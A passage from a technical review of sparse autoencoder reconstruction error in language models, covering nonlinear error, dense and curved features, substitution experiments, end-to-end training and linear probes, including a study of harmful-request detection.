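Engels and colleagues tested whether a better choice of features and coefficients would reduce the nonlinear error, as it should if a weak encoder were the cause. They kept the dictionaries of SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and replaced the encoders with a greedy search called gradient pursuit, which used the same number of features on each token as the original encoder. The total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part stayed almost constant. They suspect that the search mainly corrects simple errors such as shrinkage.

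The amortisation gap therefore seems to explain little of the nonlinear error in these SAEs. This evidence is not conclusive, because a greedy search can also miss the best description, and the dictionaries were trained to work with the original encoders.

The second attempt used SAEs from other parts of the model. The residual stream at layer 20 is the sum of the residual stream one layer earlier and the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks in between. A linear regression on SAE reconstructions of these three components predicted 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10% of the total error. Some of what one SAE misses can therefore be recovered from SAEs elsewhere in the model, which is relevant to features that span several layers. The reconstruction x̂ at layer 20 itself predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this figure is misleading because the nonlinear error, x −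 x̂ − (Bx + c), contains x̂ by definition.

### What linear predictability implies

Linear predictability shows that the error is systematic. The SAE fails in a consistent way along certain directions in activation space, and a matrix fitted on some texts identifies those directions on others. Shi and colleagues add that this does not make the predictable part a set of interpretable features, since the fitted matrix B has no sparsity requirement.

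An error that can be predicted linearly from the activation x does not show that any feature is missing from the dictionary. If an SAE has every true feature but gives each coefficient at 90% of its correct value, its error is 0.1x, which is linear in x. Engels and colleagues considered this possibility because the reconstructions for Gemma were about 10% shorter than the activations. Uniform shrinkage alone would make the predicted error point in the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity near 1, but they measured about 0.5, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

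That rules out uniform shrinkage but not uneven shrinkage. If an SAE underestimates one feature by 10% and a perpendicular one by 50%, the error is still a linear function of x, although it no longer points along x. Both features are in the dictionary, so linear error doesn't have to come from missing features. The nonlinear error can also contain ordinary directions in the activation, such as the feature that fell below the threshold in the earlier example.

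We cannot tell from the regression what the error contains, so more specific tests are needed. The main candidates are features too rare for the dictionary to include, dense signals that the sparsity constraint penalises, and curved features that need many directions to represent.

### Rare and domain-specific features

If the error contains features that the dictionary lacks, a second SAE trained on the error should find them. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, tried this on three kinds of text that are unusual in SAE training data: chemistry, Russian, and debates at the United Nations. They froze an SAE trained on general text. The second SAE received the activation x as input, but its target was the first SAE's error. It had only 1,024 features, about five of them active per token, and it trained on a billion tokens from one domain.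 Adding its output to the first reconstruction reduced the FVU in every case:

| Text | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.429 → 0.284 | 0.449 → 0.298 |
| Russian | 0.545 → 0.275 | 0.343 → 0.287 |
| UN debates | 0.307 → 0.226 | 0.332 → 0.244 |
| General text, first SAE only | 0.281 | 0.328 |

On general text, the second SAE was almost never active and changed the variance explained by less than 1%. On Russian text, adding it lowered Qwen's loss with the reconstruction in place from 4.72 to 2.06, so the missing features mattered to Qwen's predictions.

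The last row of the table shows that absent domain features explain only part of the error. The second SAE reduced the error on specialised text to about the level on general text, and slightly below it in some cases, but the remaining error was still about a quarter of the variance.

As a comparison, Koriagin and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole Qwen SAE on UN debates. This lowered its FVU on the debates from 0.307 to 0.150 with about 50 active features, but raised its FVU on general text from 0.281 to 0.485. A dictionary of the same size can therefore halve the error on one kind of text if it loses features needed for other text. This suggests that some of the ordinary error also comes from a shortage of suitable directions, although UN debates are a narrow kind of text and may be easier to describe.

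Training on the error is not essential to the method. Adding 1,024 randomly initialized entries to the first SAE, and training only those, reached the same FVU on UN debates with about three more active features per token. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that ensembling two SAEs by adding their reconstructions is equivalent to joining their dictionaries. A second SAE therefore enlarges the dictionary for a chosen purpose, and it also raises L0.

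### Dense signals

A sparsity objective is badly suited to information that is relevant on nearly every token, such as the token's position in its sentence. Suppose an activation contains 500 perpendicular components of strength 0.1. Their combined squared length is 5, more than the 4.73 of the earlier three-feature example. But keeping one reduces the squared error by only 0.01, so with a penalty of 0.25 per active feature, all 500 go into the error.

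SAEs do learn strong dense signals. In many SAEs, some features are active on 10 to 50% of tokens, and researchers had wondered whether these were accidents of training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and identified the features active on more than a tenth of tokens. They removed the subspace spanned by these features from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, which had far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE had dense features as before. The density therefore comes from the activations.

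Dense features often come in pairs that point in opposite directions, so each pair can represent both positive and negative values of one quantity. Representing that quantity takes up one of the active features on almost every token.

Sun and colleagues also found functions for many of these features. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, and others raise the probability of all tokens with a certain first letter. One group near the end of the model lies in directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing one of these features still changed how spread out the model's predictions were, but the effect was much smaller when the researchers froze the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its length. The model apparently adjusts its confidence by adding length in a direction that has no other use. An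 SAE that fails to reconstruct this component could change the model's confidence without losing any concept that a person would name.

Other dense features seem to have no fixed meaning. In the middle layers, each feature in a pair may be active throughout passages on a different subject, and the subjects change from text to text. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and used a language model to judge which of two sets of example passages each completion resembled. For the 11 pairs that worked best, the result was unclear in 2 to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. A single written description would misrepresent such a feature even if the SAE reconstructed it perfectly.

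These experiments show that dense signals exist and that the model uses them, but they cover only features in the dictionary, so they don't measure how much of the error is dense. An indirect argument comes from training SAEs on Gaussian noise, which has no sparse structure. Shi and colleagues report that the error scales as dictionary size to the power −0.04 for noise, compared with −0.26 for activations from GPT-2 Small. Doubling the dictionary lowers the error by about 3% in the first case and 16% in the second. A noise-like component in real activations would therefore leave error that a larger dictionary hardly reduces.

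A more direct test of the dense explanation is to give the SAE a dense side channel, a few directions that it may use on every token without their counting toward its sparsity. Engels and colleagues suggested this design, and Delisle and Tan's bypass method is a version with a single direction. Outside Qwen-2.5-7B, the bypass reduced the content error only slightly, so one strong dense direction is rarely the main cause. Delisle and Tan's experiments do not rule out a component that occupies hundreds of weak directions, as in the example above. They also found that TopK SAEs with 64 active features had a lower content error than a description by 64 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. A dense description therefore cannot replace a sparse one, though it might still be a useful addition.

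### Curved and multi-dimensional features

Language models place the days of the week and the months of the year roughly on circles. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found similar curved shapes for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation along such a curve changed the model's output smoothly, so the shapes matter to its computation.

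An SAE that can use two features at once needs only four directions to reconstruct a circle of radius 1 perfectly, one each way along two perpendicular axes. If it can use only one feature at a time, it needs many directions around the circle. With N evenly spaced directions, a point on the circle can be at an angle of up to π/N from the nearest one, so the error can be up to sin(π/N) long. Keeping the error below 0.1 takes 32 directions, and keeping it below 0.01 takes 315.

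Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. For a feature that fills part of a sphere of radius t in d dimensions, an SAE that uses at most k directions per token, with k less than d, needs at least

C × (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

directions to keep the length of every error below ε, where C does not depend on ε. With k = 1, reducing the error tenfold takes at least about 10 times as many directions in two dimensions and 100 times as many in three. When k reaches d, a set of d axes is enough (or 2d with coefficients that cannot be negative). They also prove that an L1 penalty rewards extra directions even when the axes are already in the dictionary, for the same reason that it rewards absorption.

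Real SAEs use dozens of features per token, which is enough to represent a circle. Bhalla and colleagues examined how five types of SAE represent curved features at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with L0 values of 64, 128 and 256. For each curved feature, they selected SAE features one at a time according to how much of the curve each explained. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of selected features exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupies. In the curve for years, individual SAE features responded to a decade or to a final digit, and only the whole group traced the curve.

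The reconstructions largely preserved the curves, so this increases the number of active features more than it increases the error. However, the study included only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, and it tested known concepts, so it provides little evidence about what the remaining variance contains.

If an SAE represents a circle with several directions, using one at a time, the error changes sign each time the activation passes a direction, so a linear regression explains very little of it. Doubling the number of directions would cut the squared error to about a quarter. If such errors made up much of the nonlinear part of the error, and wider SAEs gave each curve more directions, the nonlinear part should shrink with width, but it hardly changed at the two middle layers.

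Curved features might also add to the error indirectly, by taking up dictionary entries. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a decision about where to place each new entry. Suppose a curved feature occurs on 10% of tokens, and one more entry would lower its loss by 0.001 whenever it occurs. That entry would lower the average loss by 0.0001. Using the entry for an undiscovered feature that occurs on one token in 100,000 would lower the average loss by at most 0.00001 if the feature's strength is 1. The entry would therefore go to the curved feature, leaving the rare feature in the error.

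Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a curved feature represented by n directions is proportional to n^−β. If β is greater than α, the number of features discovered grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If β is less than α, the number grows more slowly than the dictionary, and most new entries go to curved features that the SAE has already discovered. In one simulation with a single curved feature and α = 0.5, an SAE with 100 million entries discovered only 3 million features.

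Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. They measured a β of about 0.05 for SAEs trained on the surface of a sphere in six to eight dimensions. Their highly speculative estimates of α, from the scaling laws of language models, range from 0.07 to 0.34, which would put SAEs in the bad regime. But this β applies only if every point lies at the same distance from the centre. When they let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, as the strength of a real feature probably does, the SAEs stopped improving after about 2d directions and learned ordinary axes.

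Public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B also show little sign of the problem. If thousands of entries covered one curve, many of them should be nearly parallel. In an SAE with about 262,000 entries, only 10 to 100 had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour, and the nearest neighbour of each active one was never active.

Changing the SAE's design is another way to test the explanation. Dalili and Mahdavi replaced single directions with small groups of directions that activate together, so that one group can represent a whole circle. In Mistral-7B, two groups covered most of the representation of months, which an ordinary SAE had split among dozens of features. On GPT-2, the grouped SAEs had less absorption than ordinary SAEs with a matched budget, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Grouping directions made multi-dimensional features easier to find but did not reduce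 the error.

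## Putting the reconstruction back into the model

The structure in the error vector matters for causal claims only if the language model uses it. To test this, researchers replace the activation x with the reconstruction x̂ at one layer and compare the model's next-token probabilities with the original ones. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a web page about a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, reports that this substitution gives a KL divergence of 0.10 from the original predictions and raises the loss from 2.94 to 3.05. The geometric mean of the probability on the correct token therefore falls by about 10%.

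A figure like 0.10 is hard to judge by itself, since almost any change to x disturbs the predictions. A natural control is to replace x with x + ‖ε(x)‖u, where u is a random unit vector, and run the model again. This new point is as far from x as x̂ is, so the two have the same squared error. If the reconstruction does more damage, the SAE's error must lie in directions to which the model is unusually sensitive.

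### Gurnee's experiment

Wes Gurnee made this comparison in 2024 on GPT-2 Small, using 2 million tokens in passages of 128. Joseph Bloom had trained the SAEs, which had about 24,000 features for each layer of the residual stream. At every layer, the reconstruction changed the predictions more than the random point did, with a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high and an increase in loss two to four times as large. Gurnee called the errors pathological because SAEs trained to minimise squared error had produced worse errors than random ones of the same size.

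For SAEs on attention outputs, the KL divergence was only 0.9 to 1.7 times that of the random change. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap there. An attention layer's output is only one term in the sum that makes up the residual stream, whereas a residual stream SAE has to reconstruct the combined output of all earlier layers.

Shrinkage was one possible explanation, because it makes reconstructions shorter than the activations they replace. Gurnee found that it did not explain the gap in the residual stream, although the change in length explained more of the gap for attention outputs.

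The errors might also build up over a passage, because an SAE may make similar errors on many tokens, while random changes to different tokens are independent. Gurnee therefore replaced only the activation at token 32 and followed the predictions for 16 tokens. All the divergences were smaller than before, but at token 32 the reconstruction still caused more than twice the divergence that the random point did. The same was true at the next token, except in layer 11.

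The gap varied widely between tokens. For individual tokens at layer 6, Gurnee compared the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from 500 random points per token. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as the average random point, and many others did far more. The best predictor of a large gap was a large gap on the same token at other layers, and the gap did not correlate with the token's frequency. Some tokens thus seem hard for SAEs in general, which fits Engels and colleagues' finding that SAEs of different widths fail on the same tokens.

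### The dispute over the baseline

A purely random direction may be too weak a control, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. For a small change δ, and with suitably chosen axes, the KL divergence is roughly

Σⱼ sⱼδⱼ²

where sⱼ is the model's sensitivity along axis j. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of the variance of the activations lies along two of ten axes, and that the model's sensitivity is 1 along those two and 0.1 along the other eight. A purely random change of length 1 spreads evenly over all ten axes and gives an average divergence of 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28. A change that follows the variance of the activations gives 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91, or more than three times as much. An SAE whose errors followed the variance of the activations would therefore look pathological next to the purely random change.

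Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel used a more realistic control in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024). They drew random activations from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones, and moved each real activation towards a random one. This changed the model's predictions much more than moving it in a purely random direction. Moving it towards another real activation changed them even more, which seemed to show that the model is especially sensitive to feature directions.

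Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this design. Moving a fifth of the way from x to another activation y gives 0.8x + 0.2y, which adds some of y but also removes a fifth of x. An SAE's error does not necessarily remove any of x. So they drew two random activations y₁ and y₂ with the right covariance and used the direction y₁ − y₂, which does not contain x. With this correction, directions from real activations had only slightly more effect than directions from random ones. In a note added to the earlier report, Heimersheim accepts that the baseline may explain much of its result on sensitive directions.

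When Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's experiment, reconstructions again did much more damage than purely random changes. But changes along y₁ − y₂, scaled to the length of the SAE's error, generally did a similar amount of damage to the reconstructions. At layer 6, the damage from the two was nearly equal for SAEs with a range of L0 values. How closely they matched varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not determine why.

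The new baseline depends on which tokens are used to compute the covariance. Delisle and Tan found that in Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each passage lowered the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. The baseline's random changes can therefore lie almost entirely along one direction or be spread over many, depending on whether those first tokens are included.

If the baseline is sound, an SAE's error is about as harmful as a realistic change of the same length. We would expect this if the error consists of features that the SAE left out or underestimated, since activations vary along those features. Gurnee's result then no longer shows that SAE training produces especially harmful errors. But the error still does much more damage than a purely random change, so it is not harmless noise.

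Lee and Heimersheim also rescaled the errors of ordinary SAEs to compare them at equal lengths, and found that errors from SAEs with a lower L0 had a larger effect. Sparser SAEs usually have longer errors too, which adds to the damage.

An activation can change somewhat without much effect on the model's predictions. In Heimersheim and Mendel's tests on GPT-2 Small, the predictions barely changed until a random change had rotated a real activation by about 40 degrees. This plateau did not appear when the starting point was random. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found plateaus around SAE reconstructions too, so the model responds to them much as it does to real activations. But moving an activation towards a reconstruction had slightly less effect than moving it towards the real activation behind that reconstruction, which suggests that the SAE had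 lost some information.

### Performance on tasks

A low average divergence on ordinary text does not guarantee that the model keeps all its abilities after the substitution. Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on 1,000 questions from Lambada, a benchmark in which the model predicts a particular word from the passage before it. Without an SAE, GPT-2 Small answered 26.6% correctly. Inserting an SAE lowered accuracy slightly at an early layer and appreciably at a late one. The loss on the benchmark was about the same with the SAE at layer 10 as at layer 11, but accuracy was lower at layer 11.

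The SAEs also failed on longer texts. They were from the same set that Gurnee used, and Bloom had trained them on passages of 128 tokens. L0, the reconstruction error and the model's loss all rose steeply after position 128, most of all in layers 1 to 4. A substitution result is therefore evidence only about texts that resemble the SAE's training data.

*Line of Sight* (2025) found an even larger failure in a model that takes both images and text. Replacing the activations with reconstructions only at image tokens slightly lowered the model's accuracy on questions about pictures. Replacing them at all tokens brought accuracy close to chance, and the model no longer gave coherent answers. The paper attributes this to the SAEs having been trained mainly on image captions with simple instructions, whereas the test used more complex multiple-choice questions.

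*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared a new kind of SAE with ordinary ones in three matched pairs on GPT-2. On natural text, the new SAEs met the paper's standard for being no worse than the ordinary ones in average KL divergence. But in all three pairs, the model was less accurate with the new SAE at completing sentences with the right one of two names. The original model got 99.66% of these sentences right. The task depends on a narrow computation that contributes little to an average over ordinary text.

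Most of these tests insert one SAE at a time, and the damage grows quickly as more are added. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured a loss of 3.55 in Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs at three layers and 7.83 with SAEs at seven. With five SAEs at a different set of layers, the loss was almost 10, worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency. This is partly because each later SAE receives activations that the earlier ones have distorted. Anders and Bloom found that inserting an SAE early in GPT-2 Small tended to raise the squared error of later SAEs and the number of features they used.

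### Training on the model's output

Squared error predicts these effects poorly. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak correlation between the length of a random change to an activation and the change in the model's loss. The effect could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the change's direction. One response is to train the SAE to preserve the model's output.

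Braun and colleagues trained end-to-end SAEs by replacing x with x̂ in the language model, whose own parameters stayed fixed. The training loss is the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions with x̂, plus an L1 penalty on the coefficients. It has no term that penalizes the difference between x̂ and x.

On GPT-2 Small, for L0 values between 50 and 300, end-to-end SAEs raised the model's loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs with the same L0. At layer 6, an ordinary SAE with an L0 of 43 raised the loss by 0.228, while an end-to-end SAE with an L0 of 40 raised it by 0.099. The end-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the ordinary SAEs larger dictionaries or twice as much data did not noticeably improve them. Part of the increase in loss from ordinary SAEs therefore comes from what they are trained to reproduce, and can be avoided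 without giving up sparsity.

Olmo and colleagues kept squared error as the training loss and changed how the SAE selects its features. Where a TopK SAE ranks features by their coefficients alone, their gradient SAE ranks them by

fᵢ × (1 + β|vᵢ · g|)

where g is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the activation, and β sets how much the gradient counts. With β = 1, the three features in the earlier example, where the weakest has the largest effect, would score 3.0, 1.2 and 3.3. A limit of two features would then keep the first and third, which matter most to the output. The gradient depends on the token that actually comes next, so this selection uses information that the activation alone does not contain.

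At layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, gradient SAEs had about the same reconstruction error as TopK SAEs, but their reconstructions raised the model's loss slightly less, mainly at higher L0. At an L0 of 32, 34% of their features were inactive, compared with 43% for TopK. Their features were also more effective for steering. On average, adding a feature's direction to an activation raised the probability of the tokens it points towards more than five times as much as adding a TopK feature's direction did.

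### A short final fine-tune

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of the benefit of end-to-end training does not require training on the output from the start. The SAE first trains on squared error as usual. For the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5 and 10% of a typical training run, the loss becomes

½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α × KL divergence)

The procedure resets α on every batch to make the two terms equal in size. This fine-tune reduced the rise in the model's loss by 20 to 50%. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training for k = 40, 80 and 160, in about half the time. At k = 20 it did worse and had not finished converging. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) applied the same kind of fine-tune to transcoders, which predict a block's output from its input, and found that this could improve the model's performance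 with the transcoder in place.

The error the fine-tune corrects seems simple. Karvonen got more than half of the benefit while limiting the change in each of the SAE's weight matrices to rank 2, which can alter the matrix's output in only two directions. Adding a small linear correction after the SAE gave about 60% of the benefit. Combining such a correction with the fine-tune brought almost no further gain, so the two methods probably remove the same error. An SAE could hardly learn thousands of missing features from a rank-2 change, so at least this part of the damage probably does not come from missing features.

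Chen and colleagues addressed the mismatch by training small changes to the language model instead of changing the SAE. On the public Gemma Scope SAEs, this removed 30 to 55% of the rise in loss. With seven SAEs inserted into Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the loss from 7.83 to 2.78. But the resulting explanation describes the modified model, and applying it to the original would require showing that the changes did not alter the computation in question.

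### Other routes to the same output

Training on the output raises a similar problem even when the language model stays fixed. Many different activations can lead to the same predictions. An end-to-end SAE might therefore produce an x̂ that gives the right output through computations that the model does not normally perform. Braun and colleagues raised this objection themselves, and added a second version of their method to address it. Its loss also includes the squared difference between the original and the new activations at every later layer. They compared three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small that raise the model's loss by similar amounts:

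| Training | L0 | Rise in loss | Length of x̂ relative to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (ordinary) | 69 | 0.145 | 0.92 |
| Output only | 28 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
| Output and later activations | 37 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

The last column leaves out the first token of each passage. With output-only training, x̂ is on average less than a third as long as x, so the error vector is at least 69% as long as x. Deleting this error hurts the model's performance no more than deleting the much smaller error of the ordinary SAE. The size of the error is therefore a poor guide to its importance when comparing SAEs with different training objectives.

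The model still works with such short vectors because each block rescales the residual stream to a standard length before using it. But each block adds its output to the stream as it was before rescaling. If an activation of length 100 shrinks to 31 and the next block adds a vector of length 10, the added vector is about three times as large relative to the activation as it should be. Consistent with this, later-layer activations were much further from the original ones with the output-only SAE than with the ordinary one. Correcting for length reduced the difference but did not remove it.

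Other evidence suggests that output-only training leaves the SAE too much freedom. Output-only SAEs trained from different random starting points learned quite different features, whereas the other two kinds learned similar features in each run. Lee and Heimersheim found that, at an L0 of about 30, the directions of output-only features had less effect on GPT-2's predictions than those of ordinary features. Comparing features at equal L0 may be unfair, however, because end-to-end SAEs need fewer features to reproduce the model's output. When Lee and Heimersheim extended the errors of output-trained SAEs, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. In a longer online account of these experiments, Daniel Lee (2024) suggests that output-only SAEs lower the KL divergence by using parts of activation space that real activations rarely occupy.

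Karvonen found that end-to-end SAEs also scored lower than ordinary ones on several measures in *SAEBench*, including absorption and RAVEL, even though the model's loss was similar. Karvonen offers two explanations. End-to-end training has to process the tokens of a passage together, which may produce worse features. Or the SAEs may describe the model's computation more faithfully, but in terms that don't raise their scores on these measures.

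On the same benchmark, the short fine-tune made ReLU SAEs better at detecting concepts with single features and on RAVEL, but worse at removing spurious correlations. TopK SAEs changed less, and in roughly the opposite way. The fine-tune therefore makes x̂ a better substitute for x without reliably improving the features.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem extends beyond end-to-end training. Ordinary SAE reconstructions, like the results of several other common interventions, have a different distribution from natural activations. The difference is harmless for claims about the model's output if it lies in directions that later layers ignore. But the paper constructs cases in small synthetic networks where an altered activation switches on a pathway that natural inputs never use, and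 the output still matches the experimenter's hypothesis. An experimenter who looked only at the output would have taken this as confirmation. The paper does not show that this happens with SAEs in language models.

Braun and colleagues' second version avoids most of the known problems. It does slightly less damage than the ordinary SAE with about half as many active features, and it keeps the activations at later layers about as close to the originals as the ordinary SAE does. Its features are also similar between runs, and they were at least as interpretable in a test that used descriptions written by a language model. Karvonen's fine-tune has a similar safeguard, because it still trains on the squared error at the SAE's own layer. In one test, training on KL divergence alone gave almost the same divergence on new text but a much larger squared error. Still, closeness at later layers is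 only indirect evidence that the model is computing its output in the usual way. It is also measured by averaging squared errors, so it can miss a small difference that has a large effect.

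## What classifiers can read from the reconstruction and from the error

Substituting x̂ for x shows how much a model loses without the reconstruction error, but not what the error contains. Researchers can test for specific content with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on activations to detect one labelled property, such as whether a statement is true. The probe has one weight per coordinate and a constant, and computes a score:

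s(x) = w · x + c

A positive score counts as "yes". A common measure of a probe's quality is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random "yes" example scores higher than a random "no" example. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

Researchers can train such a probe on the activation x, on the reconstruction x̂, on the error ε(x), or on the coefficients of a few SAE features. Because x is the sum of x̂ and ε(x), the score of a probe trained on x splits exactly:

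w · x + c = w · x̂ + w · ε(x) + c

Applying that probe to x̂ alone would therefore lose the term w · ε(x). The experiments below instead train a new probe for each kind of vector, so a probe on x̂ can find another direction with the same information.

A new probe trained on the error can also detect a very weak signal. Suppose a concept has strength 2 when present and 0 when absent, and the SAE gives it a coefficient of 1.8 when present and 0 when absent. The error then contains 0.2 of the concept when it is present and none when it is absent. If nothing else in the error varies along that direction, a probe with weights ten times as large separates the two cases as well as a probe on x does. High accuracy on the error therefore does not mean that the dictionary lacks the concept, or even that much of the concept is in the error.

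### Probes trained on the error

Tim Hua ran the probing experiments in *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* (Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues, 2025). Hänni and others had shown theoretically that a feed-forward block with random weights can compute whether two features are both present and store the answer along a separate direction. Hua suspected that language models contain many such derived features, and that SAEs leave them in the error because they are weak and rare.

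The test used statements by Bob or Alice, such as "Bob: The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia". Hua trained probes for three basic properties, including who is speaking and whether the statement is true, and for the exclusive-or (XOR) of each pair. The XOR of "Alice is speaking" and "the statement is true" is true when exactly one of them is true. A linear probe cannot compute this from two separate directions, so it needs a direction for the XOR itself.

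As Hua had expected, probes predicted the XORs more accurately from the error than from the reconstruction, although accuracy on the reconstruction was also very high. Sam Marks suggested to Hua that SAEs may miss these combinations because the combinations make no sense as concepts. But probes also predicted the basic properties more accurately from the error than from the reconstruction, and even more accurately than from x. This was surprising because the error is computed from x and cannot contain information that x lacks. Perhaps the SAE had removed unrelated features that made the properties harder to predict. Hua tested this by removing unrelated SAE features from x before probing, but this gave no real improvement over x.

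The likely cause was the optimiser, AdamW, which Hua had used at its default settings to train the probes. AdamW changes each weight by a similar amount per step whatever the size of the gradient. The error vectors were about half as long as the activations, so one step changes the score on an activation about twice as much as on an error vector, and settings that suit one may not suit the other. Hua then fitted the probes on a varied set of classification tasks, using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Accuracy rose for every kind of vector and was highest for x. The XOR comparison also relied on AdamW, so it is weak evidence that derived features collect in the error.

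The error contains readable information about ordinary concepts. A badly tuned optimiser can lower a probe's accuracy, but it can't produce high accuracy on new examples if the information is absent. This fits Engels and colleagues' finding that a linear function of x predicts much of the error, since the error then contains many of the directions in x.

### SAE features as inputs

Hua's classification tasks came from a larger test of whether SAE features make better probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or a name belongs to a basketball player. They thought a probe on a few meaningful features might do well when training data are poor, because an ordinary probe has many more weights that can fit chance patterns in the data.

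For each task, they took Gemma 2 9B's activation x at the last token and picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average coefficients differed most between the two classes. They trained a logistic regression on these features and compared it with five methods that used x directly, including logistic regression and small neural networks. To imitate a practitioner, they chose the best method for each task on validation data and measured its AUC on test data. They did this once with only the five methods that used x and once with the SAE probes added.

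With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test AUC. The researchers then cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions.

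SAE probes also often generalised worse to changed texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but only 0.64 on French translations of the same sentences. The feature did not activate on the French phrase. The SAE may represent that phrase with a different feature or leave it in the error, and this test cannot distinguish the two.

An earlier result from Anthropic was slightly more favourable to SAE features. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to detect biology-related misuse, using each feature's highest coefficient anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used the highest coefficients, the share of data sets on which SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also combined information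 from all tokens, using learned weights.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied in more detail the task of detecting whether a user's request is harmful. Their 4,046 training examples were harmful and harmless requests from public data sets. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, texts designed to make a model comply. Some of the harmless ones quoted a harmful request but asked only for something innocuous, such as its word count. Another 3,850 examples tested generalisation to requests from other sources and to jailbreaks that did not occur in training.

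A linear probe on x in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 features could fit it, but they did worse on the unfamiliar prompts, where the researchers had expected them to have an advantage. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the probe on x.

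They also trained probes on the whole reconstruction. The table shows how far these fell short of the probe on x:

| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts, familiar kinds | Unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Gemma Scope) | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

### How much of the shortfall comes from the error

A probe on a few SAE features can fail because the information it needs is in the error, or because that information is in the reconstruction but spread over features the probe does not use. On familiar prompts, classifiers did almost as well on the reconstruction as on x, so the error explains very little of why single features failed there.

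The loss is larger on unfamiliar prompts. If the shortfall of 0.048 is in AUC, the score falls from 0.999 to about 0.95, and the probe misranks about one pair in 20 instead of one in 1,000. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that SAEs discard information relevant to harmful intent. But fine-tuning reduced this shortfall by only about a fifth, while closing about half of the gap for probes on SAE features, so much of its benefit probably came from arranging information better among the features rather than recovering it from the error.

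Even when a probe really does do worse on x̂ than on x, this does not show that the error represents the concept. Suppose the concept has the value c, an unrelated quantity has the value n, and the activation x is (c + n, n). A probe on x can subtract the second coordinate from the first and recover c exactly. If the SAE keeps only the first coordinate, x̂ is (c + n, 0) and the error is (0, n). The probe on x̂ does worse because it can no longer cancel n, but a probe on the error cannot recover c either, because the error contains only n.

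Smith and colleagues list several possible causes of the SAE probes' poor results and guess that more than one contributes. The dictionary may lack some directions, which would leave their information in the error. The SAE may also have learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. And an SAE may represent misleading patterns in the training data just as well as the real signal, so making a probe sparse would not steer it toward the signal.

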